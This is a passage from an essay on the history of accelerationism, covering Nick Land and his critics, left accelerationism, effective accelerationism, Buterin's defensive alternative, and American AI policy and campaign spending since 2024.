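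The arithmetic holds only for laws about particular products. Legislators can also write rules that outlast any one product, for instance by making a company liable for whatever harm its machines do. Land himself has not always believed that nothing can interfere. "Teleoplexy" lists states, cities, intelligence agencies and large companies as bodies that could divert the process. It grants that on some paths they might abort the singularity, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI", and that the left might take hold of the state to do this. Anyone who accepts that list has reason to care who controls those bodies, which makes the indifference of U/acc hard to justify.

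### Noys, Le and Žižek

Noys objects to the effect of Land's theory on its adherents. According to Johnson's summary in *Dark Trajectories* (2013), Noys argues that anyone who tries to be revolutionary by applying market forces more thoroughly becomes another cog in the capitalist machine, and can hope for nothing beyond what is already offered by neoliberalism, the programme of deregulation and privatization that began in the 1970s. Noys had made the same point by including the word "Thatcherism" in his early label for the Warwick group.

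Land would accept most of this. He never promised that the cog would benefit, and he describes its replacement as the likely result. In his 2014 remarks he also agreed that talk of self-organizing machines and talk of deregulation were extremely interconnected. He offered the connection as evidence for his thesis, but it could equally support Noys's. Land's theory closely matches what the defenders of capitalism were saying in the decade when he wrote it, either because they had all noticed the same fact or because he had absorbed the mood of the time. The slower growth of the following decades fits the second explanation better.

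Le is a more sympathetic critic. He thinks that most later accelerationists have profoundly misunderstood Land, and that Land changed sides each time for the same reason, to cure people of the belief that the universe revolves around them. Land first expected an uprising to do this and later a superintelligence. But Land's account of capital does not meet the standard Le sets out, because it gives capital human traits. Land describes it as invading, hiding, recruiting agents and biding its time, much as a human conspirator or Wintermute would.

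Land's best defence is that he means purpose only in the biologist's sense, in which the eye is for seeing although nobody designed it. "Teleoplexy" makes this comparison explicitly. On this reading nobody has to be directing capitalism, but the rest of the theory becomes weaker too. Natural selection has no plan and is not obviously intelligent, so if capital has purposes only in that sense, calling it an intelligence adds little to saying that it grows and adapts. Land sometimes writes as if intelligence were just self-reinforcing growth. The claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence is then almost true by definition, and it is no evidence about whether the process will ever produce a machine that can think.

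The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek made an objection to Marx that is even more damaging to Land. Marx believed that capitalism both drives production forward and holds it back, and that a society rid of capitalism would keep the drive and lose the obstacle. In *The Fragile Absolute* (2000), Žižek replied that the obstacle produces the drive, so a society that removes one will lose the other. Land makes the same assumption as Marx about a different obstacle. He thinks that states, families and property law hold capital back, and that it would move faster without them. But profit depends on property, property depends on someone to enforce it, and governments have repeatedly rescued the banking system from its own runaway processes. Even if these institutions restrain capitalism, they also help drive it, as Deleuze and Guattari thought when they made reterritorialization half of what capitalism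 does.

"Teleoplexy" outlines an answer. Land argues that legal ideas of ownership and personhood are already misleading, and that they disguise how far capital has come to act by itself. He expects money to move out of political control and onto encrypted digital networks, with machines taking over the work that states now do for markets. This is a definite prediction, and some of it has come true. A cryptocurrency can settle a payment without a court, but it cannot evict a tenant or guard a power station. Tuomas makes a similar point about nature, arguing that a changing climate may bring down the industrial system before it can free itself from human beings. Land allows for such an ending too. He writes that a negative conclusion to his research programme would amount to an adequate ecological theory of the age of human influence on the planet.

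In November 2025, Noys judged that only the pro-capitalist kind of accelerationism has lasted. By that judgement, Land has prevailed over his rivals on the left, but only partly. As Le points out, the investors and engineers who now call themselves accelerationists say that the machine works for humans, which Land always denied.

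## Left accelerationism: keeping the technology and ending capitalism

Left accelerationists want to use the technology developed under capitalism to build a society beyond it. Like Land, they are impatient with a left they find nostalgic and suspicious of machines. But they reject his view that technology needs capitalism to advance, which implies that ending capitalism would also end the acceleration. If they are right, people could keep the automation and do away with the profit motive.

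### Fisher's break with Land

Mark Fisher argued against Land in *Terminator vs Avatar*, a 2010 talk at the Goldsmiths workshop that he later published with Urbanomic. James Cameron's film *Avatar* invites its audience to side with forest people against an industrial army, but it was made with some of the most advanced computer graphics of its day. Fisher saw the same contradiction in much of the left. He asked who wanted to give up suburbs and pubs for "the organic mud of the peasantry". Since hardly anyone did, he argued, people could get beyond capitalism only by using what it had made.

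Fisher admired Land for taking this seriously. In a passage that appears in This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013), he contrasts Land, who lived by his theory to the point of psychosis, with academic Marxists who give papers about class antagonism and then go to the pub. But he thought Land had misjudged capitalism. Land had expected capital to throw off its human disguise, as the robot in *The Terminator* loses its skin, but retro pop and cute advertisements for Apple computers came instead. In the excerpts on the website Neon Vagabond, Fisher traces the mistake to Land's neglect of reterritorialization, the process that keeps bringing old forms back. He adds that near-monopolies such as Microsoft and Walmart dominate capitalism, which he calls "an anti-market".

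Fisher (2013), in *A social and psychic revolution of almost inconceivable magnitude*, describes the result as "profound cultural deceleration". Politicians who deregulated the economy also praised the traditional family, and the most up-to-date radio station played only what listeners could have heard in the 1990s. But pop music is a poor measure of technology, and smartphones spread through the rich countries in the same years. The slower growth of world output since the 1970s is better evidence for his view.

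Fisher wanted to accelerate only the desires and processes that capitalism starts but cannot contain. He rejected the idea of making capitalism worse until it collapsed, because it treats everything that people make under capitalism as belonging to capitalism. His best example was the music of the 1960s, which companies sold because rebels were also customers. But he admitted that marketing had triumphed over rebellion, which means that capitalism did contain it.

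### The manifesto and the four demands

Alex Williams started out closer to Land. In "Xenoeconomics", a 2008 blog post that Neon Vagabond also excerpts, he described capital as an alien form of life and proposed using its structures against the state. Fisher asked how anyone could do that without repeating neoliberalism. By 2013 Williams had moved much closer to Fisher. That May, he and Nick Srnicek published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking.

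Srnicek and Williams begin with climate breakdown, scarce resources and financial crisis, which they think existing politics cannot handle. They blame both the right's economic programme and the left's "folk politics", its preference for local projects, direct action and leaderless assemblies. They argue that these methods cannot defeat opponents whose power is global and runs through everyday infrastructure.

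Srnicek and Williams accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In physics, a car that rounds a bend at a steady thirty miles an hour is accelerating, because its direction changes. They make a similar distinction about society. In their view, capitalism moves fast but only in the direction of profit, and they want a society that can choose its own direction. They argue that capitalism now holds technology back, since companies fight over patents and sell slightly better versions of the same gadgets.

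They also point out that Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work about three hours a day. Output per person in rich countries has grown roughly as much as he expected, yet most full-time employees still work seven or eight hours. This is good evidence for their claim that technology is necessary for a better society but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

The manifesto proposes taking over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and using them for common ends. Its model is Cybersyn, a project of Chile's socialist government in the early 1970s. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which alerted managers when a figure left its normal range. The system used mostly negative feedback, to keep the economy steady. The 1973 coup ended the project before it could be tested on a large scale.

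Srnicek and Williams apply the idea of positive feedback only to politics. They want popular control of the media, an alliance of scattered groups of workers in insecure jobs, and a network of thinkers like the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek founded to revive free-market ideas. Success in each would help the other two. Unlike the loops that Good and Land describe, which continue without most people's consent, this one would stop if people lost interest.

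Srnicek and Williams turned this strategy into a programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015), which mostly avoids the word "accelerationism" because it had acquired too many meanings. The book makes four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. The demands support one another. A basic income lets people refuse bad jobs, so employers have to raise wages, and higher wages give them a reason to automate. Shorter hours share out the remaining work. People will accept these changes only if they stop regarding a job as proof of worth. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year and people take the whole gain as free time, a forty-hour week falls to twenty hours in thirty-five years. The failure of Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week suggests that people would have to fight for that free time.

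### Whether technology needs capitalism

In his 2017 introduction, Land replied that the manifesto depends on a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. For him, capital is whatever makes a society accelerate, so anything that kept technology accelerating would be capital, whatever its supporters called it. He added that left accelerationism already seemed to have turned back into traditional socialism.

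This settles the argument by definition. The Soviet Union industrialized very quickly in the 1930s without private investors, so Land would have to count its planners as agents of capital. His theory would then no longer require markets or profit, even though it relied on them to explain why the process keeps going.

Governments paid for the early internet, satellite navigation and the Moon landings, which suggests that technology can advance without the profit motive. But the Soviet economy slowed badly in the 1970s, and the two superpowers paid for much of their research because they feared each other. Competition between states took the place of competition between firms. These cases give little reason to think that technology would keep accelerating without competition, and a planned world economy would need some other incentive to innovate quickly. Žižek's objection to Marx, that removing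 the obstacle to productivity may also remove the drive behind it, applies equally to Srnicek and Williams.

The recent history of AI also supports both sides. In 2012, researchers made neural networks much better at recognizing images by training them on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games. In the manifesto, Srnicek and Williams predict discoveries of this kind because they expect existing technology to be full of unused "pre-adaptations". But sales of the consumer gadgets they dismissed had paid for the chips, and most of the companies that developed the discovery did so for profit.

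### Prometheanism and the revision of the human

The manifesto calls for "a Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment". Ray Brassier, who had co-edited Land's collected writings, defended this ambition in "Prometheanism and its Critics". The essay appeared in the 2014 anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, which also includes Fisher's talk, the manifesto and Land's "Teleoplexy". Brassier defines Prometheanism as the claim that there is no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and their world. His main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who fears that technology will upset the balance between what people make and what they are given, such as birth and death. Brassier asks why that balance deserves protection, and suspects that a religious belief lies behind the idea that suffering has a meaning which medicine would spoil.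 He makes a good case that a limit is not valuable just because nobody chose it. His argument answers one objection to remaking human life, but it does not address Yudkowsky's worry about whether people could control the result.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani gave the project an account of reason. In "The Labour of the Inhuman" (2014), he argues that being human means binding oneself by reasons. Someone who says a wire is copper is also committed to saying that it conducts electricity, and has to withdraw the claim if it doesn't. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of a commitment, and working them out may change what it meant. Negarestani applies this to humanity, so people who take their humanity seriously must be ready to revise their idea of what a human being is. Land also wanted to move beyond the existing human being, but he relied on capital to do it, whereas Negarestani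 relies on people arguing with and correcting one another.

Xenofeminism applied similar reasoning to sex and gender. Its 2015 manifesto, by the collective Laboria Cuboniks, ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" In it, the collective rejects appeals to nature as a justification for inequality and calls for technologies such as hormone treatment to serve emancipation.

### Negarestani against forecasts of superintelligence

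In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani accepts that machines could have minds, because he thinks a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. But he argues that general intelligence is a social achievement. He imagines an automaton with basic senses and memory, and says that to think about an objective world it would also need language and a community whose members can hold it accountable for what it says. In his view, a machine that only got better at reaching fixed goals would not become more intelligent in this sense.

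He draws two objections to forecasts of superintelligence from this. The first is that if a mind were so alien that no human concept applied to it, people would have no grounds for calling it intelligent. This is a problem for Vinge's strongest claims about unpredictability, but much less of one for Good's. Chess players cannot follow all the reasons for a modern program's moves, yet they know it plays better than they do because it wins.

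Negarestani's second objection is to the idea that a machine could become generally intelligent through prediction alone. The most exact version of this idea is a theory Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It bases predictions on every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. Negarestani draws on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Given any such method, someone can write a program that works out the method's next prediction and then outputs the opposite. Solomonoff's theory avoids this problem only because no computer could carry it out in full. Negarestani concludes that a general mind must also be able to invent and criticize the concepts in which it describes its data.

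Putnam's result rules out a perfect learner, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require one. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs machines better than people do, and human designers have blind spots too. Negarestani's social argument is more relevant to takeoff, because it supports Hanson's doubts about a single project that leaves everyone else behind. It is weaker against a fast takeoff in general, since the community could consist of many machines that criticize one another's work at machine speed. Language models fit his view only in part. They acquired their general abilities from a huge record of what people had written to one another, but mainly by learning to predict it.

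### Technocracy, power and human welfare

The most obvious objection to the manifesto is that experts would end up in charge. Srnicek and Williams write that secrecy, "verticality" and exclusion have their place in politics, and they define democracy by its goal, collective self-mastery, instead of by voting or discussion. Planners could easily claim to serve that goal even if nobody could remove them. Srnicek and Williams answer that central authority must be legitimate, under collective control and balanced by looser networks, but they describe no procedure for exercising that control.

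Other critics thought Srnicek and Williams underestimated the power they wanted to take over. Wark (2013), in *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, praised them for putting climate change near the start, but found their grasp of the present only partial and their text rather old-fashioned. *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts their view with that of the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who argued that acceleration in itself only makes capital stronger. Srnicek and Williams can answer him in theory by distinguishing speed from acceleration, but this does not explain how anyone would take control. The historian Fred Turner, reviewing *Inventing the Future*, recalled earlier hopes of this kind, noting that social media promised intimacy but became a set of commercial stages that produce data for states and corporations.

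Two further criticisms concern what accelerationists leave out when they discuss technology. E-flux's *Notes on Blacceleration* objects that they overlook slavery's founding role in the accumulation of capital. An essay in the art magazine Fillip interprets the dream of free-floating spaceships as a wish not to depend on finite resources or other people's labour. Both criticisms make it harder to treat infrastructure as neutral and assume that a better government could simply take it over.

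Left accelerationists can also neglect human welfare. Fewer working hours would clearly benefit people, but the manifesto also looks forward to a "properly alien future", and Negarestani's commitment to reason could require changes that few people want. In a review of the anthology, O'Sullivan traced the problem to its lack of a theory of the subject, the person who is supposed to live through the change. Negarestani can reply that the people concerned must take part in the reasoning, so nobody may treat them as raw material, but this protects them only if the others keep listening to them.

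Srnicek and Williams dealt with some of these criticisms in later books. In *Hegemony Now* (2022), Williams and Jeremy Gilbert examined how finance and technology companies had gained so much power. In *After Work* (2023), Srnicek and Helen Hester, a member of Laboria Cuboniks, turned to unpaid work at home, which would remain even if all paid jobs were automated. Full-time American housewives spent about as many hours on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, despite new appliances, partly because standards of cleanliness had risen.

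### Srnicek on the AI industry

Srnicek's latest book, *Silicon Empires*, treats AI as an industry that companies and governments are fighting to control. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025), AI looks set to consolidate the power of the largest technology companies. The book's chapter list pairs companies with strategies: Amazon with infrastructure, OpenAI with the most advanced models, Google with the conglomerate and Meta with openness. It also contrasts an American strategy of innovation with a Chinese one of diffusion, or spreading AI through the economy.

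In 2013 the manifesto complained that capitalism could produce only better gadgets. Srnicek is now concerned with who will own a technology that capitalism has produced in abundance, and his answer resembles Fisher's "anti-market" more than Land's runaway competition. A Public Seminar article (2026) that draws on the book describes a growing fusion of technology companies with the state, and reports that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have changed their policies since early 2024 to permit cooperation with the American military. That counts against Land's forecast that capital would escape political control. It also makes the manifesto's plan harder to carry out, because anyone who wanted to repurpose this infrastructure would now have to take it from both the companies and the governments that depend on them.

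## Effective accelerationism and its defensive rival

Effective accelerationists want governments to leave the companies that own technology alone, so that AI and energy use can grow as fast as possible, whereas left accelerationists wanted to take technology away from those companies.

### A joke that spread

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a tweet he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had put a lot of money into AI safety.

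In an online conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, described how effective accelerationism started. They had talked in live audio chats at three or four in the morning, with perhaps twenty people listening. Verdon had talented friends who became depressed after reading predictions of doom, and he wanted to spread an equally contagious optimism. Bayeslord was worried about politics. Bostrom had argued in 2019 that if some easily made technology could destroy civilization, only extremely thorough surveillance and effective world government might prevent it. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation and thought its supporters were gaining money and influence.

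He also said that they had published only short statements of principle, partly because they were busy, and had found that this gave critics little to attack. The brevity also makes the doctrine hard to define. Both founders have said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, for example, though opponents often accuse e/acc of rejecting all work on AI safety.

### The founders' case

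The fullest early statement of effective accelerationism is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published by Beff Jezos and bayeslord in July 2022. They argue from physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into waste heat, and that life, evolution and intelligence all result from this tendency. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many agents. In their view, capitalism is a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization, an idea that a footnote credits to Land. They conclude that people should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations.

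On this view, growth is therefore good in itself, whoever benefits from it. Verdon concluded, in a post that Mother Jones quotes, that charity is a waste because, unlike a corporation, it is not a self-sustaining, growing organism. The founders also have no particular loyalty to biological life. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars.

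Verdon measures progress by energy use, on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilization that uses P watts has a rating of (log₁₀ P − 6)/10. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives 0.73. With 2 percent annual growth in energy use, humanity would reach a rating of 1 in about 310 years, and a rating of 2, roughly the output of a star, some 1,160 years after that. But energy use is a poor measure of what people get out of it. An LED lamp gives the same light as an old bulb for a small fraction of the power, so replacing every old bulb in a city with an LED would count as a decline unless people found new uses for the electricity they saved. The founders do say that civilization should convert energy into "utility", but that would make energy only a means to what matters.

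The founders of effective accelerationism base their case for markets on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose firms that aren't growing make up half of an industry, and firms that grow by 20 percent a year make up the other half. Average growth is 10 percent, and a year later it is 10.9 percent, because the faster firms have become a larger part of the industry. If the two rates are −10 and +30 percent, the average again starts at 10 percent but rises to 13.6 percent. The founders infer that regulation slows progress by making firms more alike. They add Hayek's argument that no central authority knows enough to steer an economy.

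Many supporters apply the same reasoning to competition among AIs, which the 2022 text does not discuss. They expect AIs that compete for customers to be safer than one AI under a government's control, because buyers will reject unreliable products. Competition should reduce faults that harm the buyer, but it works much less well against harm to everyone else, as the history of pollution shows.

Verdon grants that more variance increases the potential for disaster as well as for success. Selection can tolerate disasters only if each one is confined to the company that causes it. If each of 100 companies has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that ruins it alone, about one company fails that year and the others learn from it. If an accident at any of them would ruin everyone, the chance of getting through the year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Competition therefore reduces the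 risk of a single tyrannical AI but increases the risk of an accident that nobody survives. The founders mainly discuss the risk of tyranny.

### What England's bound proves

The physicist Jeremy England, whose work the founders cite, studied how much heat a living thing must release when it copies itself. He derived a minimum in a preprint, England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, and published the result in a journal in 2013. In its simplest form it reads:

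Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Q is the average heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. ΔS is the change in entropy, or disorder, inside the system, in units of k. The growth rate g is how often each replicator copies itself, and δ is how often a copy reverts to the exact ingredients it came from. The left side is the total entropy produced. If a replicator copies itself once an hour and a copy reverts once in a million hours, the total must be at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If copies last ten times as long, the minimum rises to 16.1.

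The proof starts from the fact that the laws governing molecules allow every motion to run backwards. The more heat a process releases, the less likely its reverse is. England sorted the possible arrangements of molecules into those with one bacterium and those with two, and averaged over the paths between them. Two bacteria almost never turn into one bacterium and some food, so a bacterium that divides must produce a lot of entropy.

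England estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat. He also found that a self-copying RNA molecule must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole and has about 10 available. DNA is far more durable and would have to release 16, so it could not copy itself as fast.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that even this is too strong. He accepts the general inequality between entropy and reversibility, but not its application to populations with fixed growth and decay rates. He shows that for a population of n replicators, the minimum becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n, which rises without limit as the population grows, although the entropy produced in making each replicator is finite. No real replicator can therefore both multiply and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual.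 Real organisms decay into other substances. A dead bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen, and its decay rate has no general connection with the heat released when it formed.

The founders' argument would fail even if England's bound held exactly. The bound sets a minimum and gives no reason to exceed it. England admired *E. coli* for wasting so little energy, and a bacterium that wastes less has more left for growth. The founders also write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, but the exponential in England's derivation compares a process with its reverse, not one future with another. Burning a tank of petrol would release a great deal of heat and be almost impossible to undo, but the petrol can sit for years if nobody lights it. England's separate hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which the founders cite by name, does concern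 which structures are likely to form. Under this hypothesis, matter driven by an outside source of energy may settle into arrangements that absorb that energy well. Whether it does so depends on the system, and the hypothesis does not cover economies.

The step from physics to ethics is weaker still. The claim that life dissipates energy implies nothing about what people ought to do unless they ought to do whatever nature tends to do, and few people believe that. One reader, commenting on the founders' text, imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Even if dissipation were the goal, human effort would hardly matter, since the sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses.

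The founders' best reply is to drop the claim that the universe wants anything and start from the survival of life and intelligence, which many people value. Living things need energy to survive, most of it lies beyond Earth, and a civilization that stops growing may lose out to one that doesn't. Their text makes this argument when it recommends seeking new sources of energy "to maintain the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself". The argument is valid, but it now depends very little on physics. It gives people a reason to expand eventually. Whether they should build AI as fast as possible depends on how likely it is to kill them, which can't be determined from thermodynamics.

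The founders also need to show that whatever survives will be worth having. They assert, without evidence, that non-conscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage and so are nothing to worry about. If this is false, competition could produce a huge, energy-intensive civilization in which nobody is conscious.

### Andreessen's techno-capital machine

Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of several prominent technologists to add "e/acc" to their online profiles. In the early 2023 conversation, he said he wasn't sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He thought society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, which makes politics a fight over shares of a fixed total. Verdon agreed, telling him he had "nailed it".

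*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023) calls the combination of technology and markets "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". In this machine, innovation lowers prices, lower prices leave people with more to spend, and their spending on new wants pays for more innovation. Andreessen also lists Land among his "patron saints" (Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*). Fortune (2023) described Andreessen's text as an "effective-accelerationist manifesto" and noted that it ends with a list of enemies.

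Andreessen takes the self-reinforcing loop from Land but reverses its outcome. He writes that the machine "works for us", that people will always be the masters of technology, and that Earth and other planets could support 50 billion people or more. Here he also differs from Verdon, who expects machines to carry consciousness to the stars.

Andreessen thinks people will still have a place in the economy mainly because of the theory of comparative advantage, which he says guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The theory shows that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by trading, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a person can manage one report or one meal. The person should cook, because a meal takes the machine as long as ten reports but takes the person only as long as one. But if an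 hour of the machine's time costs a dollar, a meal made by the machine costs ten cents, and the person earns at most ten cents an hour. People could still live well if they owned the machines or received part of the proceeds. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals".

He also wants to put intelligence and energy "in a positive feedback loop, and drive them both to infinity". AI would help design better power stations, and the power would run more AI. The speed of growth depends on the form of the loop, which he doesn't specify. If each quantity grows in proportion to the level of the other, both grow exponentially. They could reach infinity only if each raised the other's percentage growth rate, which is ruled out because power stations take years to build.

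Andreessen calls it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was delayed. Like Yudkowsky's argument from the daily death toll, his argument leaves out the lives that a delay would save if it made a catastrophe less likely.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied a month later in the essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that technology has usually done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that displaces humans as the most powerful species. Even a friendly superintelligence might leave people with little to decide, like the pampered humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

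Buterin proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He acknowledged that the idea was close to differential technological development, but he put more weight on spreading power widely. His example of a defensible place was Switzerland, where mountains made conquest hard and so helped people govern themselves. Where attack is easy, he argued, people either live in danger or accept a strong protector who may become a tyrant.

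Buterin divided defence into four areas. Two are physical. One covers large threats, for instance through local power supplies that keep working in a war, and the other covers microbes. The third area is computer security, where people can easily agree on who the attacker is. The fourth is protection from false or manipulative information, where people often cannot agree on this, so he preferred not to rely on a central censor and favoured tools such as notes that users with opposing views have rated helpful.

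Protection from disease shows how this kind of defence can work without controlling people's behaviour. If each infected person infects three others, an epidemic grows, just as the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor did. If filtered air, ultraviolet lamps and quick tests together prevent 70 percent of infections, each infected person infects an average of 0.9 others and the outbreak dies away. These measures would work against a natural or an engineered virus, and nobody would have to identify the attacker in advance.

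Buterin described d/acc to e/acc supporters as a more selective version of their view. He objected that speeding up everything includes speeding up weapons. People who are enthusiastic about American military technology, he wrote, assume that the leading military power will always be on the right side. He also worried about concentrated power, whether in a government or in a single AI company. He therefore agreed with e/acc in opposing Bostrom's surveillance state, but he didn't share e/acc supporters' trust that markets would produce enough protection. Clean air in a public building protects everyone who enters, including those who didn't pay for it, so private buyers will pay for too little of it. Buterin therefore wanted new ways of funding such goods.

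Attack and defence are often hard to distinguish. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Defences also take time to build and install, so if superhuman AI comes within a few years, most buildings will still have their old ventilation.

Buterin addressed this problem in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025). He thought AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so speeding up good technologies would not be enough. He first suggested legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, governments could prepare a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures from several international bodies every week.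 The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so no government could stop its rivals' chips while keeping its own running.

A 99 percent cut would undo between six and seven doublings of computing power, so the pause could provide a useful delay. But it would work only because very few companies can make advanced chips, and d/acc is supposed to reduce that kind of concentration. Buterin's all-or-nothing design limits what the signatories could do with their power, but they would still have it, and an e/acc supporter could fairly say that Buterin had come closer to Bostrom than he intended.

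### American politics since 2024

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing policy on AI and cryptocurrency among their reasons. That month the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. After the election, Andreessen had a senior role on Trump's transition team, according to The New World. Sobchak describes him as an official adviser to the White House.

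Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and a new order three days later made American dominance in AI the goal. In February Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for faster permits for data centres and power supplies. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

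Companies and investors also spent heavily on elections, in 2024 mainly through Fairshake, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and two cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent about 10 million dollars against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about 40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and both lost. The money may have mattered less than it appears, because Trump carried Ohio by eleven points and any Democrat would have struggled there. Fairshake also said little about cryptocurrency in its advertisements, so the results don't show that voters agreed with its policies.

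In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors created a similar fund for AI, Leading the Future, which started with more than 100 million dollars. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Supporters of regulation then raised money too. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards.

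Much of this agrees with e/acc, but few of the people responsible have declared allegiance to it. Verdon founded the movement, and Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added its name to their profiles. The New Atlantis also mentions Jim O'Neill among the figures who took notice of the movement. He became deputy health secretary in 2025, a post with little influence over AI policy. Trump and Vance justify deregulation by citing jobs and competition with China, arguments that politicians might have made at any time in the past forty years and that don't depend on e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics.

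The administration has also done things that an effective accelerationist should oppose. It imposed tariffs, bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and demanded a share of the revenue from certain chip sales to China, all of which replaced the market's judgement with the government's. The Action Plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which are closer to what Buterin recommends. A donor can also oppose state laws without believing in going as fast as possible, and Brockman's company paused some of its training in 2026.

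Andreessen is the clearest documented link between the doctrine and the policy. He was a declared supporter with access to the president, but his firm had also invested in dozens of AI companies, which gave it ample reason to want fewer rules. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White calls both effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. Her description is too dismissive of Verdon, who was defending machine successors before he had any political allies. It fits the campaign money better, since cryptocurrency investors had paid for a similar campaign a year earlier without any such philosophy.

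## Whether the two traditions share a lineage

Andreessen acknowledged taking the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. Most other links between the accelerationists and the singularity writers are harder to establish. The strongest evidence is a citation or acknowledgement, which shows that a writer knew an idea and where it came from. Personal or financial contact, such as a debate, a job or a donation, is weaker because it shows only that people had the opportunity to pass ideas on. Resemblance is the weakest, since two groups can reach similar ideas separately or take them from a common source.

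### What Land was reading in the 1990s

Land knew the work of at least one singularity writer early on. "Machinic Desire" cites Moravec's *Mind Children*, and "Meltdown" quotes Drexler on building machines atom by atom. The Extropians admired both Moravec and Drexler, so by 1994 they and Land shared part of a reading list. Land used Good's term "intelligence explosion" twenty years later, in "Teleoplexy".

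Land drew mainly on other sources, however. In their introduction to his *Fanged Noumena*, Mackay and Brassier name Kant, Wiener, Gibson, Deleuze and Guattari, the logician Kurt Gödel, the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft and the films *The Terminator* and *Apocalypse Now*, among others, but nobody who had forecast an intelligence explosion.

The case for Vinge's early influence on Land rests mainly on the word "singularity". The book's subject index lists it for a page of "Circuitries", which came out in 1992, a year before Vinge's NASA paper. Land could have picked up the word from Vinge's earlier journalism and fiction. He could equally have taken it from Deleuze, who borrowed it from mathematics to describe the points where a system's behaviour changes. Triple Ampersand (2019) traces Land's "meltdown singularity" to Deleuze and Guattari and to Georges Bataille, a French writer who thought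 people crave extreme experiences and find them in waste and sacrifice. Unless a citation turns up in the CCRU's scattered pamphlets, the only link with Vinge and the Extropians in these years is a resemblance.

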